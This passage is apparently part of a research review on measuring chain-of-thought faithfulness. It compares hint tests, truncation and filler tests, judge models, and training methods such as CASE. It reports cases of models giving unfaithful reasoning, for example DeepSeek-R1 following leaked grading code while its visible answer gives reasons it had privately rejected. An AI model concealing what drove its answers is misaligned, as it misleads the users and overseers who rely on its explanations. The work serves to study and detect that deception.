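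The comparison explains why omission is normal, but it doesn't show that the stated reasoning is true. People who argue for a conclusion they need also exaggerate and make things up. In reply, Reed agreed that unmentioned influences were probably not a serious problem, but was still worried by the model's invented claim about soccer.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that the hint test measures plausibility, because it puts the factor researchers care about ahead of all the others. This seems too strong. Researchers choose which hint to plant, but they check by experiment that it changes the answer, so they aren't judging the text by how convincing it sounds. Zaman and Srivastava describe the test better when they say it shows whether a model reports a known influence. They suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer, but the nursing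 example showed that such an explanation can still hide what the answer depended on.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

All of these arguments start from a division of texts into those that disclose the hint and those that don't. Zaman and Srivastava left this to gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 texts. It agreed with them 80 percent of the time, but with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. Precision is the share of reported disclosures that are real, and recall is the share of real disclosures that the judge reports. The percentages correspond to these counts:

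| | Humans: disclosed | Humans: not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: disclosed | 5 | 9 |
| Judge: not disclosed | 11 | 75 |

This weakens the first line of evidence less than it seems to, because 75 of the 86 texts that the judge failed really didn't disclose the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no word related to the hint, and the results hardly changed.

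They consider false alarms less important because they study texts that fail, but false alarms matter for faithful@k, which rewards a model for a single success in many attempts. The judge wrongly reported disclosure in 9 of 84 texts, or 11 percent. If it did so at random, a model that never disclosed a hint would score about 84 percent at 16 texts. The near-flat curves for metadata and black squares mean that false alarms can't be that common for every hint. False alarms probably cluster in texts that mention the professor without following him, where the score rose most. When they tried GPT-4o as the judge on the same 100 texts, it raised only one false alarm but missed 12 of the 16 real disclosures.

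*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, March 2026) examined the problem on a larger scale, using the 10,276 switched answers from the 12-model study described earlier. A list of 38 word patterns detected disclosure in 74.4 percent of the texts. Adding a panel of three models to judge the texts that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7 percent as disclosing. The next table compares the last two methods. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

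| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young had no human labels and so couldn't determine which method is more accurate.

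Young attributes most of the disagreement to two meanings of disclosure. A model may write that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, "I also arrive at B." The word patterns count this as disclosure because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, 883 of the 2,034 texts counted as disclosure only under the word patterns, and 2 only under Claude Sonnet 4.

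The argument from incompleteness is hard to apply to these 883 texts. They already mention the professor, so he wasn't left out for lack of space. If his opinion did change the answer, a text that claims the model reached the same view independently gives a false account of the reasons. Something similar may have happened in Zaman and Srivastava's data. Every text that Qwen-3-32B wrote for the professor hint on OpenbookQA contained words related to the hint, yet their judge failed 55 of the 84 texts that accompanied a switched answer.

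It can be hard to tell whether a text acknowledges dependence on a hint, even when the whole text is available. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from Redwood Research, compared two judge models on the same DeepSeek-R1 texts. Claude Opus 4.8 found a much higher rate of disclosure than the older Claude 3 Opus, whose rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues published.

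In one of these texts, an 87-year-old woman who understands her situation refuses the insulin that keeps her alive. R1 had to choose the next step, and leaked grading code gave the answer as option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its hidden reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that doctors should respect her refusal, which was option C. It also noted several times that the code gave B, and once wrote that it would "go with that" before returning to C. Its final answer was B. Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning disclosed the hint, because R1 had favoured C and switched after citing the code. Claude 3 Opus judged that it didn't, because R1 had argued against relying on the code.

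R1's visible response never mentions the code. It recommends a guardian because the patient is isolated and might have subtle cognitive problems, although R1 had concluded in its hidden reasoning that she was competent and that guardianship was inappropriate. Someone who read only the response would see reasons that R1 had already rejected.

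## Do the two kinds of test agree when applied to the same answers?

Most studies use either text interventions or hints, so when their results conflict, the cause may be a difference in the models or the questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by running both kinds of test on the same answers.

### Confidence after each step

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of test to the same answers from eight open models. Three were instruction-tuned models, the older type that writes a chain of thought when asked (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama). Two were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B). The other three were distilled models, trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1.

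The questions were all multiple-choice and covered common sense (CSQA and StrategyQA), stories that require several deductions (MuSR), the American law-school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Most came from tasks where earlier work had found that reasoning helped little, so it was reasonable to expect post-hoc reasoning.

The researchers split each chain of thought into steps $r_1, \ldots, r_N$. After each step they told the model to answer at once and recorded the probability it gave to $A_f$, the answer it chose at the end of the full chain:

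$$c_i = P(A_f \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \ldots, r_i)$$

If a model's answer is settled in advance, the probability it gives that answer might run 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 as more of the chain of thought is included. If the text moves the model towards the answer, the probabilities might run 0.25, 0.40, 0.90. This test also truncates the chain of thought, but it measures probabilities instead of only checking whether the answer changes, so it can detect a change in confidence that leaves the answer the same.

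Writing out the reasoning changed the distilled models' initial answer in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for the reasoning models.

The 65 percent is hard to interpret because the distilled models were often close to guessing when they had to answer at once. On CSQA, which has five options, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 19 percent without reasoning and 86 percent with it. A random first answer would differ from the final one about 80 percent of the time, whatever the reasoning contained. Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size, scored 87 percent on the same questions without reasoning, so the distilled model probably couldn't give a sensible answer in that format until it had written something. In that case the text was necessary, but this doesn't show that its arguments changed a considered first answer.

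The low average for reasoning models also masks large differences between tasks. On the LSAT's analytical puzzles, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32 to 89 percent and QwQ-32B's from 40 to 93 percent. On CSQA, reasoning made almost no difference to either model's accuracy.

### Where dependence and disclosure come apart

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added a hint, either a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer listed in metadata, that pointed to a randomly chosen option. When the model switched to the hinted option, GPT-4.1 judged whether the text credited the hint for the answer rather than just mentioning it.

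They expected a simple pattern. If a hint had determined the answer and the text hid this, the model should already have been confident before it wrote anything, and the curve should be flat. Two groups of answers didn't fit:

- **The text omitted the hint but guided the answer.** When a 7-billion-parameter distilled model answered CSQA questions without acknowledging the hint, its confidence in the hinted option still climbed as it wrote. Texts that did acknowledge the hint produced similar curves.
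- **The text admitted the hint but changed nothing.** When QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint on GPQA, its confidence in the hinted option was high before the first step and stayed there.

The distilled model's answers resemble the first row of the four-way table in the opening section, where the answer needs the text and the text hides an influence. QwQ-32B's answers don't need the text, but the text discloses the influence. In the shop example, the model would truthfully write that it is choosing B because the professor did, but would still choose B if someone deleted that sentence. The distilled model's text would therefore pass a text intervention and fail a hint test, while QwQ-32B's would fail the intervention and pass the hint test.

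The evidence is weaker for the distilled model than for QwQ-32B. A model that can't answer without writing will have a rising curve whatever it writes. The rise in distilled models was also often sudden, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this to mean that the whole chain was needed, but a last step that only states the answer would produce the same jump, as Garcia's experiments with answer lines suggest. So the text probably affected the answer, but the argument in it may not have.

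The types of model can also be compared as groups. The disclosure rates below are simple averages of each model's published scores on CSQA and GPQA, corrected for chance switches. The rates of change cover all the tasks.

| Type of model | Reasoning changed the initial answer | Disclosed the professor | Disclosed the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 4% | under 1% |
| Reasoning | 24% | 41% | 54% |
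| Distilled | 65% | 42% | 11% |

Instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers equally often, but only the reasoning models disclosed hints with any regularity. Distilled models changed their answers far more often, but they were no better than reasoning models at disclosing the professor hint and much worse at disclosing the metadata hint. At least for these models, how much the answers depended on the text did not predict how often the models disclosed hints.

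### Steps that matter and steps that look important

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found another case where a hint made the reasoning nearly irrelevant. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 personal stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. The hint suggested that the author was not in the wrong. The model reached that verdict in 37 percent of cases without the hint and 95 percent with it.

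To find out which steps mattered, the researchers had the model continue from every point in its own text 50 times. Let $V$ be the share of continuations that reach the original final answer when the model continues from just before a step, and $Q$ the share when it continues from just after. The step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, is

$$A = Q - V.$$

A step counted as consequential if it moved this share by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95 percent confidence. Without the hint, 58 percent of the texts contained at least one such step. With the hint, only 15 percent did. In the other 85 percent, no step was consequential, including any that mentioned the hint. A text could therefore get the top score on a hint test even if nothing the model wrote in it made a measurable difference.

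The main experiment tested whether a reader can tell which steps matter. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally important. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent.

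Du and colleagues used language models as the readers. They asked four Qwen models to rate each step in solutions to mathematics problems, then trained versions of the same four models for this task. Only about 2 percent of the steps were consequential in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning switched off. The best model without special training did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed.

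Training helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones. Among the 0.5 percent of steps that the stronger trained judges rated most important, this share really was consequential:

| Solutions | Trained judges | Limit set by measurement noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Ending in a right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

In wrong solutions, the consequential step was often the one that gave the final answer. A judge can spot that step without following the argument, which may partly explain the good result for these solutions.

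Resampling gives a ground truth about tokens because it measures whether a stretch of text changed what the model went on to write. It can't show whether the text is accurate. A logically essential step can also have zero advantage. If a model evaluating a logical expression would reach the right result from any point in its text, each part of the calculation has zero advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Importance in this sense depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show. The judges' failure is therefore a good reason not to guess from the wording which steps mattered, but it isn't evidence that the wording was false.

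### Giving a model a known reason

To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations they already know are faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava tried to create some in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. Their method, *causal diagnosticity*, edits a model's knowledge to produce two versions that give the same answer for different reasons.

In one question, the model must count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit", and the correct answer is two. A version of the model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture would still answer two, but a faithful explanation of its answer would count the countertop rather than the grape.

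A working test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The diagnosticity of a test is the share of pairs in which it does, with ties counting as half:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A test that ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 30 and gets 10 wrong scores 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks: checking a single fact, completing analogies about cities and countries, counting objects, and answering questions that take several steps. They mostly made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt. They wrote the explanations themselves or generated them to fit the edit, because a model's own explanation often didn't mention the edited fact. They also adapted Lanham and colleagues' four edits, measuring how far the probability of the answer fell, whereas the original tests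 recorded only whether the answer changed. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for Gemma-2-9B.

| Edit to the explanation | Single fact | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Planted mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
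| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Only the filler test did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The planted-mistake and paraphrase tests were mostly close to chance. Together, those two tests had given Lanham and colleagues their best evidence that meaning mattered.

The result for filler depends on using probabilities. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, filler's scores for Qwen fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, and none of the four edits scored above 0.57 on any task. Ties probably explain much of this, because a pair counts as half if replacing the explanation with dots leaves the answer the same for both members. The success of the more sensitive, probability-based version therefore gives little support to published results that only count changed answers.

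The analogy scores are also doubtful, because the edits often failed. A model should assign a higher probability to an explanation that fits the edited knowledge, but this happened for fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The new facts contradicted well-known ones, such as which city is a country's capital.

Another concern is that filler might be detecting agreement with the prompt, since the faithful explanation restates the new fact given there and the unfaithful one contradicts it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks for Qwen with MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters directly. Scores didn't differ significantly on analogies or counting. They did differ on single facts, where filler had done best, but MEMIT's edits also failed much more often there, so that comparison is inconclusive.

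If the edit worked, the researchers know which fact the model should have used, so the ground truth is about content. The filler test is a token-level measurement of how much the text supports the answer. Its success is the best evidence that such a measurement can carry some information about content.

That evidence covers only one kind of fault, in which the unfaithful explanation states something that conflicts with what the edited model has been given. A rationalisation of a hinted answer will usually cite facts the model treats as true, like the February price rise in the shop example, and these may support the answer very well. This could explain why Angdembay and colleagues found that a related measure scored hinted texts higher than unaided solutions.

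Causal diagnosticity also can't check hint tests, because it needs a test that can score an explanation supplied from outside, whereas a hint test changes the question and has the model write a new explanation. Its explanation pairs don't contain omissions, either. So the framework shows which measures of dependence can detect a contradicted fact, but not whether dependence or disclosure is the better guide to faithfulness.

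### Labels from human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* compares tests with expert annotators' labels for texts that models had written themselves. The next table shows how well several tests agree with those labels on LogiQA, again as kappa.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistake | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
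| Removing steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Truncation | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Random guesses | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

None of these tests could replace the annotators. The small differences mean little, since random guesses reached −0.15 in one column. For three of the four models, planted mistakes agreed best with the labels and truncation agreed worst. Causal diagnosticity ranked truncation above planted mistakes overall. The two benchmarks use different texts and tasks, so the rankings don't strictly contradict each other, but a researcher who chose a test by its score on one benchmark could easily pick one that scores poorly on the other.

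The labels concern content, because annotators judge whether the stated reasoning could have produced the answer. They can notice a step that contradicts the conclusion, but not an influence that left no trace in the text. When Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed 1,304 of the texts, the benchmark's documentation and data were inconsistent about the meaning of a four-way code for types of faithfulness, though this didn't affect the labels themselves.

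Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva state a broader negative verdict in the title of *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026). Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled texts covering 13 tasks and 10 models. That is more than twice as many texts as Angdembay and colleagues had, which should reduce noise, but a benchmark of any size can only evaluate a test as reliably as its labels allow.

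### Training for one test and scoring on another

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do well on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, built a framework called FaithMATE around this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Have a model write several chains of thought for each question.
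2. Score them all with one test.
3. Train the model to imitate the highest-scoring text, or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score the trained model on all the tests.

The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. The six tests were Lanham and colleagues' four edits, Tutek and colleagues' unlearning, and CC-SHAP, which checks whether the words in the question that contributed most to the answer also contributed most to the reasoning. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the study used it only for scoring.

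| Trained for | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four edits | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The four edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 96 of 144 |

Training for unlearning carried over more reliably than training for a single edit. Training for one edit improved the score on another only two thirds of the time, compared with half expected by chance. Planted mistakes and paraphrase even seemed to conflict, since training for planted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that paraphrase rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other three edits reward it for changing its answer.

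Counting improvements makes the connection look stronger than it was, because the gains were small. Most of the scores run from −1 to 1, and the average gain was 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training. Accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose in every configuration, so some of the shared improvement may come from models getting better at the task. This is a particular worry because Bentham and colleagues found that one such measure closely followed accuracy.

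One example suggests that the training rewarded reasoning that agrees with the answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a good strategy for improving health, given the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that the main benefit was often aesthetic or stress reduction, which might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implied rest and so fitted the fact best. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains on text edits to this kind of agreement.

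The new text is a better argument for the answer. It may also be a better account of how the model chose it, but the scores can't establish that, because a more persuasive rationalisation would raise them too. FaithMATE has no ground truth of its own, and tests can agree because they share a fault. Sun and colleagues say that they measure how far the tests agree and don't claim to validate any of them.

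They also left out hint tests, because the results depend so much on how researchers identify disclosure, the problem documented in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. This precaution is sensible, but it means all six tests concern either dependence or the information a model uses, and none measures disclosure. We don't yet know whether training for dependence would also make models disclose more. The closest evidence is from Jia and colleagues' training experiments, where weakening the direct route from prompt to answer made models mention hints more often.

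### Removing concepts instead of words

A newer test tries to assess content-level claims without relying on labels or on the model's response to edited text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a model's internal states when it answers directly with those when it reasons in writing, and identifies the concepts active in both. It then removes these shared concepts from the direct answer's computation and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence that concepts in the written reasoning also support the answer the model gives without that reasoning. A fall near zero may indicate rationalisation.

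Like unlearning, the test uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. It might distinguish the two models in the Paris example if researchers can find the concept of France in the first model's internal states. Neither test would show that the shop model's text left out the professor's hint.

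## Published results read as the wrong kind of claim

Many readers know a faithfulness experiment only from one sentence about it in a later paper. That sentence can easily turn a token-level result into a content-level claim, or the reverse. Nostalgebraist made such a mistake in an essay when describing Turpin and colleagues' study, and later corrected it. Several summaries of Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments are also wrong. Most of these errors are in introductions or reviews of earlier work, and they don't undermine the later papers' own experiments.

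### Changing the input instead of the reasoning

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, tested a driving model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation. In their review of earlier work, they write that Lanham and colleagues tested whether "changing features the explanation cites" alters both the explanation and the prediction. "Following Lanham et al.", they define their own test as a change to the model's input.

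An accurate description is that Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same, edited the written reasoning, and measured whether the answer changed. Changing the input and checking whether the explanation reflects the change is a different method, which Zaman and Srivastava list separately as "Counterfactual Edit".

The difference affects what the driving results can show. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images, covered a tenth of the area, and sorted 265 runs by what changed:

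| Explanation | Planned path | Their label | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 (83.4%) |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 (14.3%) |
| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 (1.9%) |
| Same | Same | Robust | 1 (0.4%) |

The label "faithful" is too strong. Blurring the images may have changed both the explanation and the path without either affecting the other. Changing only the random seed, which controls the model's random choices, also produced a different explanation in 88 of 100 scenes, so a new explanation after blurring is weak evidence that the explanation reflects the images the model was given.

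Their formula for a perfectly faithful model has a related problem. With $X$ for the input, $R$ for the explanation and $T$ for the path, it requires

$$I(R; T \mid X) \approx 0,$$

so that the explanation adds no information about the path once the scene is known. Suppose that in one scene the model sometimes writes that it will stop and sometimes that it will slow down, and the car does whatever the model wrote. The path depends on the text, so the quantity is well above zero. If the car ignores the text, the quantity is zero. The formula would therefore give a perfect score to text that makes no difference, which would get the worst score on Lanham and colleagues' truncation test.

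### A text intervention grouped with the hint studies

Zaman and Srivastava's introduction cites three studies for the claim that models often write unfaithful reasoning: Lanham and colleagues, Chua and Evans, and Chen and colleagues. It continues, "These findings primarily rely on hint-verbalization". This is true of the last two studies, but Lanham and colleagues used no hints.

The word "primarily" allows for exceptions, and Zaman and Srivastava describe the 2023 experiments correctly in their next section. But their case against hint tests doesn't answer Lanham and colleagues, because a text can't fail a truncation test by leaving out a hint, and someone who read only the introduction might think it does.

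Zaman and Srivastava use the name "Filler Tokens" for a different test from Lanham and colleagues' original. The original test checked whether adding dots raised accuracy, which would have been a sign of hidden work by the model. Zaman and Srivastava test whether replacing the finished reasoning with dots changes the answer. Their version is close to the starting point of Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, where the model answers without any reasoning.

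A finding of no change therefore counts against hidden computation in the original version but against faithfulness in the later one. Anyone comparing filler results from different papers has to check which version each paper used.

### Mistakes planted by researchers, and a missing example

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez et al. cite Lanham et al. and Arcuschin et al. for "silent error correction". They write that both documented cases where "models make errors in intermediate reasoning steps" but still answer correctly, and that these cases indicate hidden computation.

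That fits the cases they describe from Arcuschin and colleagues, where the model made the error itself. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, a separate model wrote the mistakes, and the model being tested could correct them openly. Its final answer was compared with its original answer, which could itself be wrong. An accurate summary would be that on some tasks the answer usually stayed the same after researchers planted a mistake.

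The November 2026 version is more careful. Barez and colleagues now refer to cases "with errors in intermediate reasoning steps", which can include planted errors, and write that the models "potentially used" steps they didn't reveal. They still cite Lanham and colleagues for silent correction.

Both versions also credit Lanham and colleagues with deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, and finding that the model still answered 12. The 2023 paper contains no such example, and none of its experiments involves deleting a single step from the middle of a chain, so the example works only as an invented illustration.

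The conclusion drawn from deleting a reasoning step has improved. In 2025, the conclusion was that the model "was not relying on the verbalised reasoning step". This could mean that the model didn't use the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, which deleting a sentence can't show. By 2026, the conclusion was that the step "had little causal effect on the output". That is a token-level claim, which such a deletion would support.

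*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) makes a broader overstatement when it says Lanham and colleagues showed that chains of thought "frequently do not reflect the actual decision process". Lanham and colleagues found that, on some tasks, the answer rarely depended on the reasoning. They had no separate way to observe the decision process, which they describe as a key limitation. But they also write that "the LLM's stated reasoning is unfaithful on some tasks", which invites the stronger reading.

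Other papers describe this correctly in a few words. Arcuschin and colleagues describe the method as "inserting reasoning errors into the CoT". Young describes the main finding as large variation between tasks in how much the reasoning determines the answer.

### Hint results as evidence that the text does no work

The reverse mistake is to treat an undisclosed hint as proof that the reasoning had no effect. A table in the November 2026 version of Barez and colleagues' paper lists the hint studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues as evidence of failures of completeness, causal dependence and causal relevance.

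The studies support the first claim. But causal relevance depends on what happens when someone changes a step in the reasoning, and the hint experiments don't do this. As in the shop example, a text can leave out the hint even though the answer depends on the argument in that text.

Barez and colleagues draw this distinction later in the paper. They write that rates of hint disclosure "reveal only part of the desiderata", and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful. The 2025 version also separates the two properties. They therefore claim more for the hint studies in the table than in the rest of the paper.

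One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. A model is given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer is 4. It writes that a cosine is 0.8 and works its way to 4. Researchers traced which activity inside the model contributed to this output. According to the 2025 version, the analysis showed that the intermediate tokens "had little causal impact on the final answer". According to the 2026 version, which credits the example to Lindsey and colleagues, the model worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 so that it would arrive at 4.

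These descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose the answer is five times the cosine, and a researcher changes the written 0.8 to 0.6. On the first description the model should still answer 4, but on the second it might answer 3. In that case the written number would affect the answer, but the text would give a false account of where the number came from.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* makes a similar jump in a figure caption. A hint changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and the caption describes this as "indicating a prompt-to-answer shortcut". The example does suggest a shortcut, but because the reasoning stays nearly the same, not because it leaves out the hint. Jia and colleagues recognise elsewhere that reasoning can be necessary "while still omitting prompt information that matters".

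### Are longer texts less faithful?

Chen and colleagues reported that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer and more convoluted than faithful reasoning. This counts against an explanation they had considered, that models leave hints out for brevity. The wording is fine in their paper, which defines faithfulness as disclosing a hint, but without that definition "longer reasoning is less faithful" sounds like a general law.

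A sentence that keeps the definition would be: "Among answers changed by a hint, the texts that didn't disclose the hint tended to be longer." This may be because a model that openly follows the professor can stop after a sentence or two, while one that doesn't mention him has to argue for his answer. If so, the extra length results from not disclosing the hint, and shortening the text wouldn't make it more honest.

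A study that measured faithfulness by deleting the reasoning text might find the opposite, that longer reasoning is more faithful. Hard problems tend to require more writing, and a model is also more likely to need that writing to solve them.

If faithfulness meant how little secret information a model can pack into a given amount of text, models trained to be brief could do worse, because they might learn to choose each word more carefully. This is speculative, and a long text has more room for a hidden code overall. But the possibility shows that a developer couldn't use Chen and colleagues' result to make a general claim about the faithfulness of a model with short reasoning.

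### CASE: training towards a token-level definition

The same problem can affect methods for making models more faithful if researchers evaluate them only with text interventions. Wang and colleagues developed one such method, *CASE* (July 2026). They call reasoning faithful if the question influences the answer only through the reasoning, as in the simple diagram from the opening section.

They fine-tune a model on four kinds of example:

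- a question with correct reasoning and the correct answer
- the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model has to give
- the question with a false hint, such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is" followed by a wrong option, but with the correct reasoning and answer unchanged
- the reasoning and answer with the question removed

The model learns to write reasoning only from the first kind. On the other three, training adjusts only how it answers given the reasoning. After training, an attention mask also stops the answer tokens from attending to the question. The answer options stay visible, and on true-or-false questions the mask covers only 80 percent of the question, so that the model still has access to what it must judge.

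Wang and colleagues use four measures of faithfulness:

- *Filler Tokens* (FT) is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning.
- *Early Answering* (EA) is the area over the curve from the truncation test.
- The *controlled indirect effect* (CIE) is the share of answers that change when reasoning for another answer replaces the original.
- The *controlled direct effect* (CDE) is the share of answers that change when a different question replaces the original but the reasoning stays the same. Here a lower score is better.

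The overall score is the geometric mean

$$G = \sqrt[4]{\text{FT} \times \text{EA} \times \text{CIE} \times (1 - \text{CDE})}.$$

CASE had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of three models and four question sets. Its average lead over the best competing method was 37 percent, and its accuracy was about the same. The table shows what each part of the method contributed for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy.

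| Version | Accuracy | FT | EA | CIE | CDE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The original model almost never needed its reasoning (FT 0.042), but it nearly always followed reasoning that supported a different answer (CIE 0.962). So even two measures of dependence on the text can give very different results.

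Most of the improvement came from the mask, which doesn't affect what the model writes. If the answer tokens can't attend to the question and the reasoning consists of dots, the model has little information to answer from. A model that guessed among four options would change its answer about three quarters of the time. The higher FT score mostly reflects what the mask hides from the model, and it isn't evidence that the reasoning has become a more accurate account of how the model reaches its answer.

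The direct effect is also difficult to interpret. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, it rose from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen3-8B, which is the wrong direction. When Wang and colleagues masked the whole question for the trained Llama model, the effect rose from 0.226 to 0.650. This increase can't come from the answer tokens attending to the question, because the mask blocks that attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's true-or-false decisions become less stable when too little of the question is visible. Another possibility is that the answer draws on traces of the question in the internal states behind the reasoning, which the mask leaves in place.

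Wang and colleagues also read two of the outputs closely. One question asks which change in the Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle, and the correct answer is the deposition of sediments. The original Llama model wrote that weathering and erosion are most directly related to the movement of tectonic plates, and chose tectonic plates. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut from the question, rather than the reasoning, drove most of the competing methods' wrong answers here. But the original model's answer follows from its bad argument, so the example isn't evidence that the model bypassed the text. In the second, more convincing example, a model trained with a competing method wrote that students could tell only the relative age of two fossils, then chose "the exact age of the fossils".

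### Could a rationalised hint pass CASE's tests?

Suppose the shop model has gone through this training. The professor's hint leads it to write that customers react slowly to higher prices, and it answers B without mentioning him. It could do well on all four measures:

| Test | Possible result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dots replace the argument | The model no longer answers B | Good |
| The argument stops early | The model doesn't yet answer B | Good |
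| An argument for road works replaces it | The model answers A | Good |
| A different question replaces the original, with the argument kept | The model still answers B | Good |

None of these tests removes the professor's hint and lets the model write its reasoning again, so none can detect the hint's influence on that reasoning. The training doesn't cover this case either, because its examples with a professor's hint come with finished, correct reasoning. They teach the model to ignore the hint when it answers, but not what reasoning to write after a hint.

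CASE might still increase disclosure indirectly, as the training methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* did when they weakened the direct route from prompt to answer. But those methods changed how models learned to write their reasoning, while the CASE mask applies only when the model answers. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model new questions with and without a hint, letting it reason afresh each time, and counting how often it discloses the hint when its answer changes. So far, the results support the claim that CASE makes answers depend more on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning discloses more of what shaped the answer.

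### How to read a reported result

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | What can follow | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning, with the question kept | Whether the answer changed | The text did or did not affect the answer in that test | The stated reasons are true or false |
| Dots added where there was no reasoning | Whether accuracy rose | Extra tokens alone do or do not help | The model depends on the reasoning it normally writes |
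| A hint added, with the reasoning written afresh | Whether the answer switched and the text disclosed the hint | The text did or did not leave out an influence | The text did no work, or its stated reasons are false |
| The question, with the reasoning kept word for word | Whether the answer changed | The question does or does not affect the answer without a change in the text | The text discloses what shaped it |
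| The model's training or attention | Scores on text interventions | Answers depend more or less on the text | The text discloses more or less |
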